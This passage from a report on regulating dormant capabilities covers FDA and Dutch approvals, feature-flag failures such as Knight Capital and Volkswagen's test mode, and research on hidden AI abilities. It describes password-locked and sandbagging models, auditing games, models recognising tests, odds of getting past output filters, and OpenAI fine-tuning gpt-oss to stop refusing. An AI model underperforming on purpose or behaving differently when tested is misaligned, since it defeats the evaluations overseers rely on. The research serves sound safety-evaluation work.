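The software went through the FDA's De Novo route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no legally marketed equivalent. The FDA treated the software as the medical device and named the compatible headphones as the equipment it runs on. Apple's study had 118 participants who felt they had mild to moderate hearing loss. Those who fitted the device themselves reported about as much benefit as those who had the same device fitted by a professional, and the two groups understood speech in noise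 about equally well. The study recorded no harm from the device.

The other feature warns of possible high blood pressure. The FDA cleared it in September 2025 for Apple Watches as old as the Series 9, which had been on sale for two years. The watch has no cuff and cannot measure blood pressure, so an algorithm checks 30 days of data from its optical sensor for signs of high blood pressure. The sensor, which people had mostly used to track their pulse, records how the blood vessels respond to each heartbeat. Apple developed the algorithm with data from more than 100,000 people and validated it in a separate study of more than 2,000.

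In that study the feature alerted about 41% of the people with high blood pressure and gave no alert to about 92% of those without it. Suppose 1,000 people wear the watch and 100 of them have high blood pressure without knowing it. The watch would alert 41 of these and miss 59. It would also alert about 72 of the other 900, so a little over a third of all the alerts would be right. Because doctors and buyers know these numbers, they can debate whether the feature is good enough, given that a person who gets no alert may feel falsely reassured.

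Both features used hardware that people had been wearing for up to two years, and Apple didn't need the FDA to certify the features when it sold the hardware. The FDA waited for a finished function with a stated use, then asked for a study of that function. This is approval at activation, as with Tesla's system, but the FDA had an easier job. A hearing aid or a blood pressure alert does one thing, and researchers can check the result for each participant within weeks. Tesla's system has to handle whatever happens on the road, and the errors that matter most are too rare to count in a trial.

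### Change control plans in use

Predetermined change control plans depend on someone approving a future ability, which neither of those authorisations did, as described. The FDA accepted one such plan before Congress wrote them into law. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training capture ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for later modifications.

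The FDA's published clearance letters mention whether a device has a plan for later changes, so anyone can count the plans. A count would reveal little about how makers use them, because the makers themselves keep the records of planned changes. *Regulating AI Adaptation* found six AI devices with retrained models, which suggests that such updates were rare as of 2024, although makers could have retrained others without any public record.

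The four approvals covered different things:

| Case | What existed on the day of approval | What the regulator accepted | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's system, April 2026 | A finished function, in cars that people already owned | The function, provisionally and in one country | Totals for the testing, without results |
| Tesla's lower speed offset, November 2026 | A finished change that restricted the function | The change, with no new approval document | A public notice |
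| Apple's two health features | Finished software for hardware already in use | Each feature for one stated use | Study sizes and results |
| A device with a change control plan | The first version and a list of changes still to come | The first version, plus each listed change if it passes the agreed tests | The plan's existence and usually an outline, but not the updates |

The last row shows the only case in which a regulator approved an unfinished capability. In the other cases, the RDW and the FDA could examine the finished capability.

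### What 24 million kilometres can show

The Dutch record is the best public evidence so far on how Tesla's system performs with ordinary European drivers, but its wording leaves some uncertainty. The RDW has not explained publicly what makes an incident "relevant". It also counts kilometres driven by cars equipped with the system, which may include some driven with the system off. The calculations below assume the system was on for all of them.

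If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. If λ incidents are expected, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ). The table applies this to three possible rates of harm. The last column gives the incident-free distance needed to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is no higher than the one in the row.

| True rate of harm | Expected in 24 million km | Chance of seeing none | Incident-free distance needed |
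|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 2 million km | 12 | Less than 0.001% | 6 million km |
| 1 per 20 million km | 1.2 | 30% | 60 million km |
| 1 per 200 million km | 0.12 | 89% | 600 million km |

The top row is a good result for Tesla, especially for a function that steers through city traffic. If the system caused a reportable injury every 2 million kilometres, driving 24 million kilometres without one would be almost impossible. If the reporting is complete, the Dutch data rule out a system that is frequently dangerous.

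The bottom row corresponds to five deaths per billion kilometres, roughly the rate for ordinary driving. A system with that rate would have an 89% chance of a clean record over this distance. The middle row's rate is ten times higher, and a system with that rate would still have a 30% chance of a clean record. A minister who takes "no relevant incidents" to mean "no more deadly than a human driver" is therefore drawing a conclusion that the data cannot support, even if it is true.

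Showing an improvement takes much longer. Suppose the system halves the death rate, from 5 to 2.5 per billion kilometres. Researchers would need about 4 billion kilometres of driving with the system, more than 160 times the Dutch total in June, to have an 80% chance of showing that improvement at the usual level of confidence. They would also have to compare similar roads, because drivers may use the system mostly on roads that are safer anyway.

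Missing reports weaken the result further. If Tesla or the RDW learned of only half the relevant incidents, 24 million kilometres would provide as much information as 12 million with full reporting, and the upper limit would rise from one incident per 8 million kilometres to one per 4 million. ETSC's complaint that Europe has no independent body to investigate such crashes therefore matters for the statistics too, because somebody has to establish whether the system was on, and the maker holds much of the data.

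The same arithmetic applies to Apple's study, where no harm among 118 participants gives an upper limit of about 2.5% on the risk of harm, or one person in 40. That would be alarming for a car, but the likely harms from a badly fitted hearing aid are discomfort and poor hearing, and the owner can take it out. The amount of harm-free use needed depends on how bad an unseen event could be, so a small study can be enough for headphones even though 24 million kilometres is too little for a car.

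Regulators can learn more from the same distance driven by counting near misses, such as when the driver had to grab the wheel, because these happen often enough to measure. The monthly reports may well contain such figures. Near misses would give an earlier warning than crashes do, but their link with deaths is uncertain and could weaken as drivers come to trust the system and intervene later.

Nearly 40,000 cars took about ten weeks to cover the 24 million kilometres. At that pace, they would need nearly five years to cover the 600 million in the bottom row, and Tesla will presumably have replaced the software many times by then. Kilometres driven on an old version are useful evidence about a new one if the change was small, as with the lower speed offset, but much less useful if Tesla has retrained the part that does the driving. Approval across the EU would produce the data much faster,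 but it would also put the system on more roads before the data had been collected.

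## Feature flags and what happened when unused code ran

The RDW could get Tesla to cut the speed offset in thousands of cars because the offset was a setting that Tesla controlled. Software companies have controlled their products this way for years, using feature flags, which are settings that turn pieces of installed software on or off without installing new code. Large companies keep thousands of these flags, so they have a lot of experience with dormant capabilities, including some that were switched on by accident.

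### How a flag works

At its simplest, a flag is an if-statement. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, gives the example of a team rewriting a slow algorithm in a town-planning game. Where the program used to call the old algorithm, it now looks up a setting. It runs the new algorithm if the setting is on and the old one if it is off. The flag then goes through roughly these stages:

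1. The developers ship the unfinished algorithm with the flag off. The code is on the live system, but no player reaches it.
2. They turn the flag on for themselves, for instance with a cookie in their own browsers, and test the new code on the live system.
3. They turn it on for a random 1% of players, which is called a canary release, and compare that group with the rest.
4. If nothing looks wrong, they turn it on for everybody.
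5. If something does go wrong, an operator sets the flag to off and the program goes back to the old algorithm, which is still there.
6. Once the new algorithm is stable, somebody should delete the flag and the old code.

A canary release is good at finding common faults but can miss rare ones. With a million players, a 1% release reaches 10,000 people. A fault that affects one player in 1,000 would appear about ten times, but one that affects one in 100,000 would have about a 90% chance of not appearing until the full release.

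The setting can be in a file that ships with the program or in a central store that every server reads. Hodgson prefers the file where possible, because a changed file goes through the same tests as changed code, but a change in the central store takes effect much faster.

A flag usually blocks only the way into a feature, so a feature that is switched off may be little more than hidden. *Feature Flag*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, recommends putting flags on the entry points that lead users to the feature instead of trying to protect every path through the code. This keeps the program readable, but code behind a closed entry can still run if another part of the program calls it. Hodgson notes that an unreleased web page may even be publicly reachable at an unannounced address.

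Hodgson divides flags into four types:

| Type | What it is for | Usual life |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Keeping unfinished or unannounced features from users | A week or two, sometimes longer |
| Experiment | Comparing versions on different groups of users | Hours to weeks |
| Operation | Letting staff turn off a feature that is failing or overloading the system | Mostly short, though a few "kill switches" stay indefinitely |
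| Permission | Giving some customers features that others lack | Often years |

Tesla's payment lock works like a permission flag, with a finished and approved function behind it, but a release flag may hide code that nobody has tested. A regulator told only that a function is "switched off" therefore knows very little about whether it is ready. Some functions also run before anyone can use them. *On the Removal of Feature Toggles* (Hoyos, Abdalkareem and colleagues, 2021) reports that before Facebook launched a new chat service, it had users' applications send dummy messages to the server without the users noticing.

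### Flags that outlive their purpose

Hoyos and colleagues also summarise a 2016 study of Google Chrome, which found that half of Chrome's flags survived more than 12 releases, or well over a year at Chrome's pace at the time. Of the flags meant to be short-lived, 53% stayed for more than ten releases. Hoyos and colleagues report that the study covered 35 releases, while *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (2022) reports 39 over five years. In Hoyos and colleagues' own sample of 12 open-source Python projects, developers removed 75% of flag components within 49 weeks.

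*Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) follows two large open-source programs to August 2025. Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, had 155 active flags, and GitLab, a platform for developers, had 403. The median flag lasted 734 days in Kubernetes and 185 in GitLab. Both programs added flags faster than they removed them. Eight flags in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab had already lasted longer than any flag ever removed from the same program, so these switches, which were meant to be temporary, are now permanent in practice.

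Commercial systems can be far larger. Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, report that the delivery company DoorDash has more than 56,000 flags and creates about 2,300 a month. In May 2026, 1,659 were stale, meaning mainly that the code still referred to them but nobody had changed them for 90 days. A flag's default in the code can differ from its live value, so an inspector who read only DoorDash's source code could be wrong about which functions were on.

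Removing old flags used to be tedious enough that teams put it off. DoorDash estimates that removing one flag takes an engineer one to two hours. Engineers accepted its AI agents' removals for 45 of 50 stale flags, at an average of 14 minutes and $4.79 per flag. At that price, clearing the whole backlog would cost about $8,000, plus the engineers' time for checking. A rule that required companies to delete unused code would be much less of a burden now than it would have been a few years ago. Engineers still need to check the removals, because in each of the five failures the agent deleted most of the unused code but missed one or two links in a chain that ran through several files.

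### A million combinations

Each flag doubles the number of versions of a program that could be running. With 20 independent flags there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. At one minute per combination, testing them all would take about two years.

Pairwise testing cuts this down drastically. The tester chooses a small set of combinations in which every pair of flags appears in all four possible states: both off, both on, and each one on alone. For three flags, four tests are enough instead of eight:

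| Test | Flag A | Flag B | Flag C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of flags. Twenty flags form 190 pairs, and eight well-chosen tests can cover all four on/off combinations of every pair.

The method relies on most faults needing only one or two settings to trigger them, which is often true. When researchers at NIST, the US standards institute, examined failures in several kinds of software in the early 2000s, one or two conditions were enough to trigger roughly 70% to 97% of them, depending on the software. None needed more than six. But none of the pairwise tests in the table has all three flags on, so they would miss a fault that needs all three. With 20 flags and eight tests, the chance of missing a given three-flag fault is roughly one in three.

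Hodgson thinks teams can manage with even fewer tests, because most flags do not affect one another. Teams should test the settings they expect to go live, the same settings with the new features off, and perhaps everything on at once. That is sensible advice for a shopping site, but it depends on the developers knowing which flags interact. In a classic example from telephony, call forwarding and call waiting each work alone but give conflicting instructions when a call reaches a busy line. *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office* (Schröder, Kevic and colleagues, 2022) warns that such interactions can go unnoticed when the flags are far apart in the code. *TS-Detector* (Rahman, Fei and colleagues, 2025) reports a manual check of five open-source projects, which found 86 cases of one flag nested inside another in one project and 62 in another.

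A maker can also reduce the problem by allowing fewer combinations. If it sells three fixed packages instead of 20 separate options, it has three versions to test, and a regulator can ask for results on each.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a feature flag turned on code the firm had stopped using nine years earlier. The account below follows the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

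Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, where other software could still call it. In 2005 engineers moved the counting step to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

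In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused Power Peg's flag. Knight installed it on the router's eight servers in stages over several days, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

When trading opened on 1 August, the flag activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. The eighth server received 212 customer orders and, because nothing stopped it, sent out millions of smaller ones. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. By the end, it had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of those stocks and sold about $3.15 billion in the other 74.

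Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". The emails were not designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. During the incident, engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The flag was still on, so those servers started Power Peg too.

Pairwise testing would probably not have prevented this, because the flag worked as intended on a correctly installed server. The fault arose because the same flag did different things on different machines. The SEC pointed out that a second person checking the installation could have caught it. Deleting the old code in 2003 would also have prevented it.

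The case is also a rare example of a regulator penalising a company over dormant code. The SEC found that Knight lacked controls to prevent the activation of code it no longer intended to use. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule (SEC, 2013). The same rule required Knight's chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls complied. In the 2012 certificate, the chief executive stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC held was not equivalent. The company certificate under Regulation 156 is similarly limited to processes.

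### Google Cloud, 2025

Google's outage on 12 June 2025 began with new code that had no feature flag, according to Google's incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). On 29 May, Google added a function to the program that checks whether each request to its cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota. Engineers released it region by region, which should have limited the damage from any fault. But the faulty part ran only when it met a certain kind of policy data, and no such data existed during the release, so the faulty code was installed worldwide before it had run anywhere.

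Two weeks later somebody entered a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, and the program crashed in all of them. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished rolling out a "red button" that disabled the function about 40 minutes after the start. Most regions then recovered, but one of the largest took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes because the restarting servers overloaded a database. Google's preliminary timeline, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), gave a total of three hours.

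Google concluded that a flag would have exposed the fault during internal testing, and promised to put one on every change to its critical programs, off by default. That conclusion is probably too confident. A flag would have let Google turn the function on for its own projects first, but the function would still have failed only when given a policy with blank fields. If nobody had tested that case, Google would eventually have turned the flag on everywhere with the fault still in place. Its other promised repairs, such as handling the error properly and spreading new data gradually, address the fault more directly.

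Flags can also cause outages. Three weeks earlier, a configuration change mistakenly turned off a flag, and parts of Google's computing service ran badly for 8 hours and 42 minutes, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2025). A regulator that requires an off switch should ask what happens when someone uses it by mistake.

The speed of the off switch matters too. Google's took 40 minutes to work everywhere, which was quick for a worldwide system. Knight's incident lasted 45 minutes, so a switch that slow would have prevented very little of the damage.

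### Volkswagen's test mode

Unlike Knight and Google, which did not know that their code was dangerous, Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation covering about 482,000 diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. The engine software recognised the official emissions test from the steering wheel position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the emission controls fully during the test but weakened them on the road, where emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to between 10 and 40 times the compliant level.

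The EPA already had a disclosure rule for such software. A maker applying for certification had to list every "auxiliary emission control device", meaning any element that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response, and justify each one that made the controls less effective. Volkswagen did not list its software. A device that weakens the controls can be legitimate, for instance if it protects the engine from damage, but one that does so in normal driving without such a reason is an illegal defeat device.

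The disclosure rule did not expose the deception, because the EPA had no easy way to find software that a manufacturer left out of its application. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on roads with portable instruments, and published the results in 2014. Volkswagen recalled cars that December, but California's tests still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, when regulators were refusing to certify its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

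The disclosure requirement did help once the software was discovered. The cars on the road did not match the description in the application, so their certificates did not cover them, and the EPA did not have to argue about whether the software was a reasonable design choice. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. A duty to list dormant or conditional functions therefore works mainly as a deterrent and still needs to be backed by tests in real use.

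### How aviation certifies code that should not run

Aviation authorities have the most developed rules for software that is installed but switched off. Most makers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA that US and European authorities accept. It distinguishes dead code, which is there by mistake, serves no requirement and cannot run in any configuration, from deactivated code, which is there on purpose. Deactivated code may run only in some configurations, or not at all, as with leftovers from an earlier product or code for a future function.

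The maker has to remove dead code and work out whether the removal makes new tests necessary. Deactivated code can stay if the maker identifies it, justifies it and shows that it will not run by accident. The evidence builds up in steps:

1. The maker traces each piece of code to a requirement, so that every function has a stated reason to exist.
2. It writes tests from the requirements and runs them while a tool records which code executes. For the most critical software, it must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.
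3. It explains every piece of code that did not run. The cause might be a missing test, a missing requirement, dead code or deactivated code.
4. If deactivated code should never run in this aircraft, the maker uses analysis and tests to show that it has blocked or isolated every route by which the code could start. If the code is for certain approved configurations, the maker sets up those configurations and tests it there.

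Suppose a company sells one engine controller for two types of aircraft, and only one type has thrust reversers. The controller uses a wire in the connector to detect which type it is in. The company has to test the reverser function with the wire in place. It also has to show that the function stays off in the other type, even if the connector is damaged or the controller restarts in flight.

DO-178C therefore separates the question of whether a function will stay off from the question of whether it would be safe if switched on. Vehicle and AI rules tend to combine them. Under DO-178C, an authority can accept good evidence on the first without deciding the second, so code for a future function can fly for years while switched off. To activate it, the maker has to produce evidence for the new configuration.

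This standard would have required Knight to delete Power Peg or find every message that could start it, including the reused flag. But the method takes a lot of work and suits products that change slowly. A company that adds 2,300 flags a month could not produce this evidence for each one, though it might do so for the few that could cause serious harm.

### Which practices carry over to AI models

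Much of this also applies to the software around a model. When a chatbot browses the web, ordinary code fetches the pages, and an administrator's setting controls whether the model's requests reach that code. The developer can release the chatbot with browsing switched off, turn it on for 1% of customers, and turn it off again if something goes wrong. A tester can leave the setting off, give the model a thousand tasks that call for browsing, and confirm from the network records that no requests went out. AI companies also use such permissions to limit some abilities to approved customers.

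These settings interact, as other flags do. If an administrator turns off browsing but leaves on a tool that runs code with internet access, the model can still write a short program to fetch web pages. Pairwise testing of the tools would catch many such gaps, but each combination must be tested on many tasks because the model may use the tools differently each time.

Output filters look similar to feature flags. A filter is a separate program that checks a model's answers and blocks any that cover, say, the production of nerve agents. The developer can turn it off for a vetted laboratory and keep it on for everyone else. But a flag blocks every request in the same way, whereas a filter has to classify each answer and sometimes gets it wrong. If a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000, somebody who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the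 company closes the account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 2%, so monitoring can matter as much as the filter's accuracy. Real attackers learn from their failures and may open new accounts, so their true chances could be higher.

The comparison does not hold for abilities in a model's weights. DO-178C depends on tracing each function to particular code, and nobody can identify the weights that hold only a model's knowledge of chemistry. Measuring which code a test executes would not help either, because in many models nearly every weight takes part in every answer. The first test question would "cover" almost the whole model and reveal nothing about its other abilities. Some models use only a portion of their weights for each token, but those portions do not correspond to abilities that a developer could list and switch off.

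Combination testing does not scale to prompts. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. Testing every pair of words would be feasible but nearly useless, because the meaning of a request depends on the whole sentence. Researchers have other ways to look for abilities hidden in a model, but none produces the kind of complete list an aircraft maker has to supply.

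How much this matters depends on whether an ability needs something outside the model. A model cannot move money without a connection to a payment system, so a developer that controls the connection can show that it has closed every route to that system. This evidence is much like the evidence for deactivated code. A model needs no connection to give advice on making a weapon, because the text itself is harmful. Only the model's training and the filters can block that advice, and both can fail.

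The disclosure rule from the Volkswagen case could carry over in part. A developer could list every rule its engineers have written that makes the product behave differently for different users, such as by country or account type, and state whether any rule responds to signs of a test. Regulators could then ask the same questions in official tests and from ordinary accounts and compare the answers, much as the West Virginia researchers compared results from the laboratory and the road. But somebody at Volkswagen wrote the test mode and could have declared it, whereas a model can learn in training to recognise a test without anyone programming it to, and its developer cannot disclose this behaviour without first finding it.

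## Experiments on finding and adding abilities in a finished model

An aircraft maker can list the functions in its software, but an AI developer has to test its model to find out what it can do. To learn how well such tests work, researchers hide an ability in a model and then try to recover it without using what they know about how it was hidden.

### Password-locked models

Much of this work follows *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which distinguishes an ability that a model shows from one that it possesses. A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and the ability is hidden if the tester doesn't know that prompt. A prompt that supplies the ability is not reasonable, so a model that can translate French words only when the prompt contains a dictionary doesn't possess the ability to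 translate French.

For most tasks, the researchers started with a model of about 7 billion parameters and collected two sets of answers to the same kinds of problem, good ones from a strong model and poor ones from a much weaker model. To lock their model, they trained it to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and poor answers otherwise. Then they tried to restore the good performance by fine-tuning the model without the password. Because entering the password showed the model's full performance, they could measure exactly how much of it each attempt had failed to restore.

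On tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a maths problem, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Training on one subject often unlocked other subjects too, even when each had its own password.

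Fine-tuning worked less well when the examples came from a weaker model. The locked model did better than that model but often stayed well below its hidden level, however many examples it got. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of a 2024 evaluation in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on answers from an earlier Claude. The problem is worse for the developer of the world's best model, because there is no stronger model to copy from.

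Without good examples, a tester can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's correct answers. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 from each round. The method needs some correct answers to start from. If a locked model solves one problem in 100, it will produce about six correct answers in the first round. If it solves one in 100,000 and doesn't improve along the way, there is only about a 27% chance that any of its 32,000 answers will be correct. In the experiments, reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability but did worse on maths, where the locked model's initial answers were very bad.

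The locks were also fairly shallow, because the researchers added them by fine-tuning finished models. In a toy experiment, tiny models trained with the lock from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock, though that was still a small number.

### Later attempts at unlocking

Experiments from 2026 mostly confirm that someone with access to a model's weights can recover a locked ability, but the choice of method matters more than the 2024 results suggested. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* tested two password-locked Mistral models, which scored only 28% and 18% after full fine-tuning. With a more targeted method, both scored about 52%. This method compares the model's internal activity when told to answer correctly with its activity when told to fail, then trains only the attention heads (parts of the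 network that carry information between words) whose coordination changes most.

Putting five worked examples in the prompt, which takes almost no effort, did about as well, with scores of 58% and 51%. A tester who relied on fine-tuning alone, instead of trying several low-effort methods, would therefore have badly underestimated both models. The test format may explain part of the conflict with the earlier result, because all the benchmarks in the paper are multiple choice, the format that needed the most examples in 2024.

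Chance also affects the results. In another experiment, the researchers simply instructed models to underperform. Full fine-tuning then brought Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, to an average of 77% on science questions, but the spread across five runs was 32 points. The targeted method averaged 89%, with a spread of 3 points. Someone who ran full fine-tuning only once could easily have reported that the model was weak.

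Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, unlocked models without any retraining. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four types of lock, and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

recovery = (accuracy after the intervention − locked accuracy) ÷ (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

Overwriting one component of the model's internal state at a single layer succeeded in 28 of 33 runs on three of the lock types, with a median recovery of 96%. Recovery is the share of the gap between the locked and honest scores that the intervention closes, so a model that scores 10% when locked and 90% when honest would score 86.8% after a 96% recovery. This method failed at every layer on the strongest lock, but a second method, which replays the internal traces that the password leaves, unlocked that one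 too.

Both methods start with recordings of the model in its honest state, which a tester can make only by knowing what triggers that state. They are therefore more useful for explaining how a known lock works than for finding an unknown one. But the second method was surprisingly insensitive to the exact password, so a tester might not need to know it precisely.

Training a very small share of a model's parameters may be enough to bring out abilities it already has. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the performance gap between a model before and after full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95% of it. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 10,000 is about 0.00014%.

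The amount of information needed to produce an ability may help show whether it was uncovered or added. According to *Bits That Count*, a few bits of information in a single example can unlock much of a model's best performance if the ability is already there, while teaching a new ability shows a different pattern. A regulator could use this distinction to decide who is responsible. If one example is enough, the developer's original assessment probably missed something. If it took a great deal of new information, the ability looks more like a later change to the product.

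### An audit without the answers

In all these experiments the testers knew which models were locked. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) withheld this information from the testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their ability on certain tests. The other team, the auditors, had to identify those two.

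The auditors first spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. They weren't allowed to train the models, and they classified only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and wrote that the only model fit for deployment was one that was in fact underperforming. They were then allowed to train the models and, after another 80 person-hours, classified two of the five correctly.

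Yet removing underperformance was easier than detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both underperforming models, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on the second, which was tested in analysis after the game. Harmless models sometimes improved too, and the auditors mistook one such model's 10-point gain on a difficult science test for evidence that it had been underperforming.

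This is fairly good news for a regulator, which mainly needs to know how capable a model is. It can train every model on the task before measuring it, without deciding which ones were holding back. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this for now. But the training has to match the task, so the tester has to think of an ability before testing for it. One of the two models underperformed only on hacking exercises, and training on other tasks didn't reveal this.

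Training can overshoot the effect of the password. Training the same model on one demonstration raised its score on the hacking exercises by about 35 points, while entering the password raised it by only 13. Erring on the high side is sensible in a safety test, but a developer could fairly dispute that the higher score reflects the product it shipped.

The game involved only one team of auditors and ten models, counting a practice round, so its results can't be used to estimate an error rate for audits in general. According to the paper, password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that underperform for other reasons. Low scores are also harder to interpret now that models more often recognise when they are being tested.

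### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Before it did so, its researchers tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods in three ways:

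- They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. Its performance on general benchmarks held up.
- They trained it to search the web and answer biology questions, using public and private datasets. Some of the training tasks involved finding errors in laboratory protocols.
- They trained it on 264 hacking exercises in which it could run commands and browse the web, with pages containing the solutions blocked.

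They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

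The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where the model had to chain many steps together, it solved exercises only when the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker who kept retrying would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional ones. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

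This is a much better test for a dormant ability than examining the released model, because it shows what a determined outsider could turn the model into. OpenAI also had the result while it could still decide not to publish the model. However, the conclusion depends on the attacker assumed, and a government could spend far more than a few million dollars.

The researchers acknowledge that their datasets were small, their scaffolding was simple, and adding back biology texts filtered out of the original training data might have raised the scores further. The hacking failures also provide only limited reassurance, because the model often managed its time badly, used tools clumsily or abandoned promising approaches, and better scaffolding could help with all of these.

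OpenAI argued partly that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, because another open-weight model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned those other models, so the comparison probably understated their abilities and overstated the risk gpt-oss added. But this kind of comparison can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, until one of them is dangerous. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

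### Measuring what later work can add

OpenAI's test covered the methods its researchers had in 2025. To allow for later ones, a tester needs some measure of how much they add, such as the compute-equivalent gain from Epoch AI's 2023 survey. As a formula:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

C is the compute used to train the model. C′ is the compute a developer would need to train a model that could match the enhanced model's test score without the enhancement.

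Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, using about 0.1% of the computing that went into its original training. On maths benchmarks it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took roughly 20 times as much computing to train. The gain is therefore above 20, meaning that a model without tools would need more than 20 times Toolformer's computing to match it. On question answering, Toolformer beat a different model that took 7 times as much computing, which shows only that the gain there is above 7.

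The survey covers 14 enhancements, including these:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Above 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| WebGPT, which browses the web | Above 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
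| LATS, an agent that searches through possible solutions | Above 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| InstructGPT, trained on human instructions and preferences | Above 3,900 on following instructions; none on many language tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

The gain from an enhancement can depend heavily on the test. In the last row, the same training produced a gain by a factor of thousands on one kind of test and no gain on others. Most of the figures are lower limits, because Epoch AI took them from other researchers' published results and ran no experiments of its own.

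The factor can also change with the size of the model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which covers improvements in the first stage of training, therefore treats the gain as a function, f(C), where C is the amount of computing the old method uses. A developer using the new method needs C ÷ f(C) to get the same result. If f is 5 for a small model and 20 for a frontier model, an experiment on the small model underestimates the gain at the frontier by a factor of four.

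Testers can also measure the change in score directly, without converting it into an amount of computing. In early 2024, independent evaluators ran agents based on different versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as fixing servers and answering research questions. With a simple scaffold, the version that had completed only the first stage of training solved 5%. OpenAI's later training raised this to 30%, about as large an improvement as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4. The evaluators then worked on the prompts and tools, and added a second model to choose among eight possible actions at each step. Their best agent solved 38%, but the 8-point gain could have been due to chance.

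They concluded, tentatively, that it is hard to add much to a model whose developer has already trained it well for such tasks. A result from November 2026 suggests otherwise, at least for one test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, and 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score.

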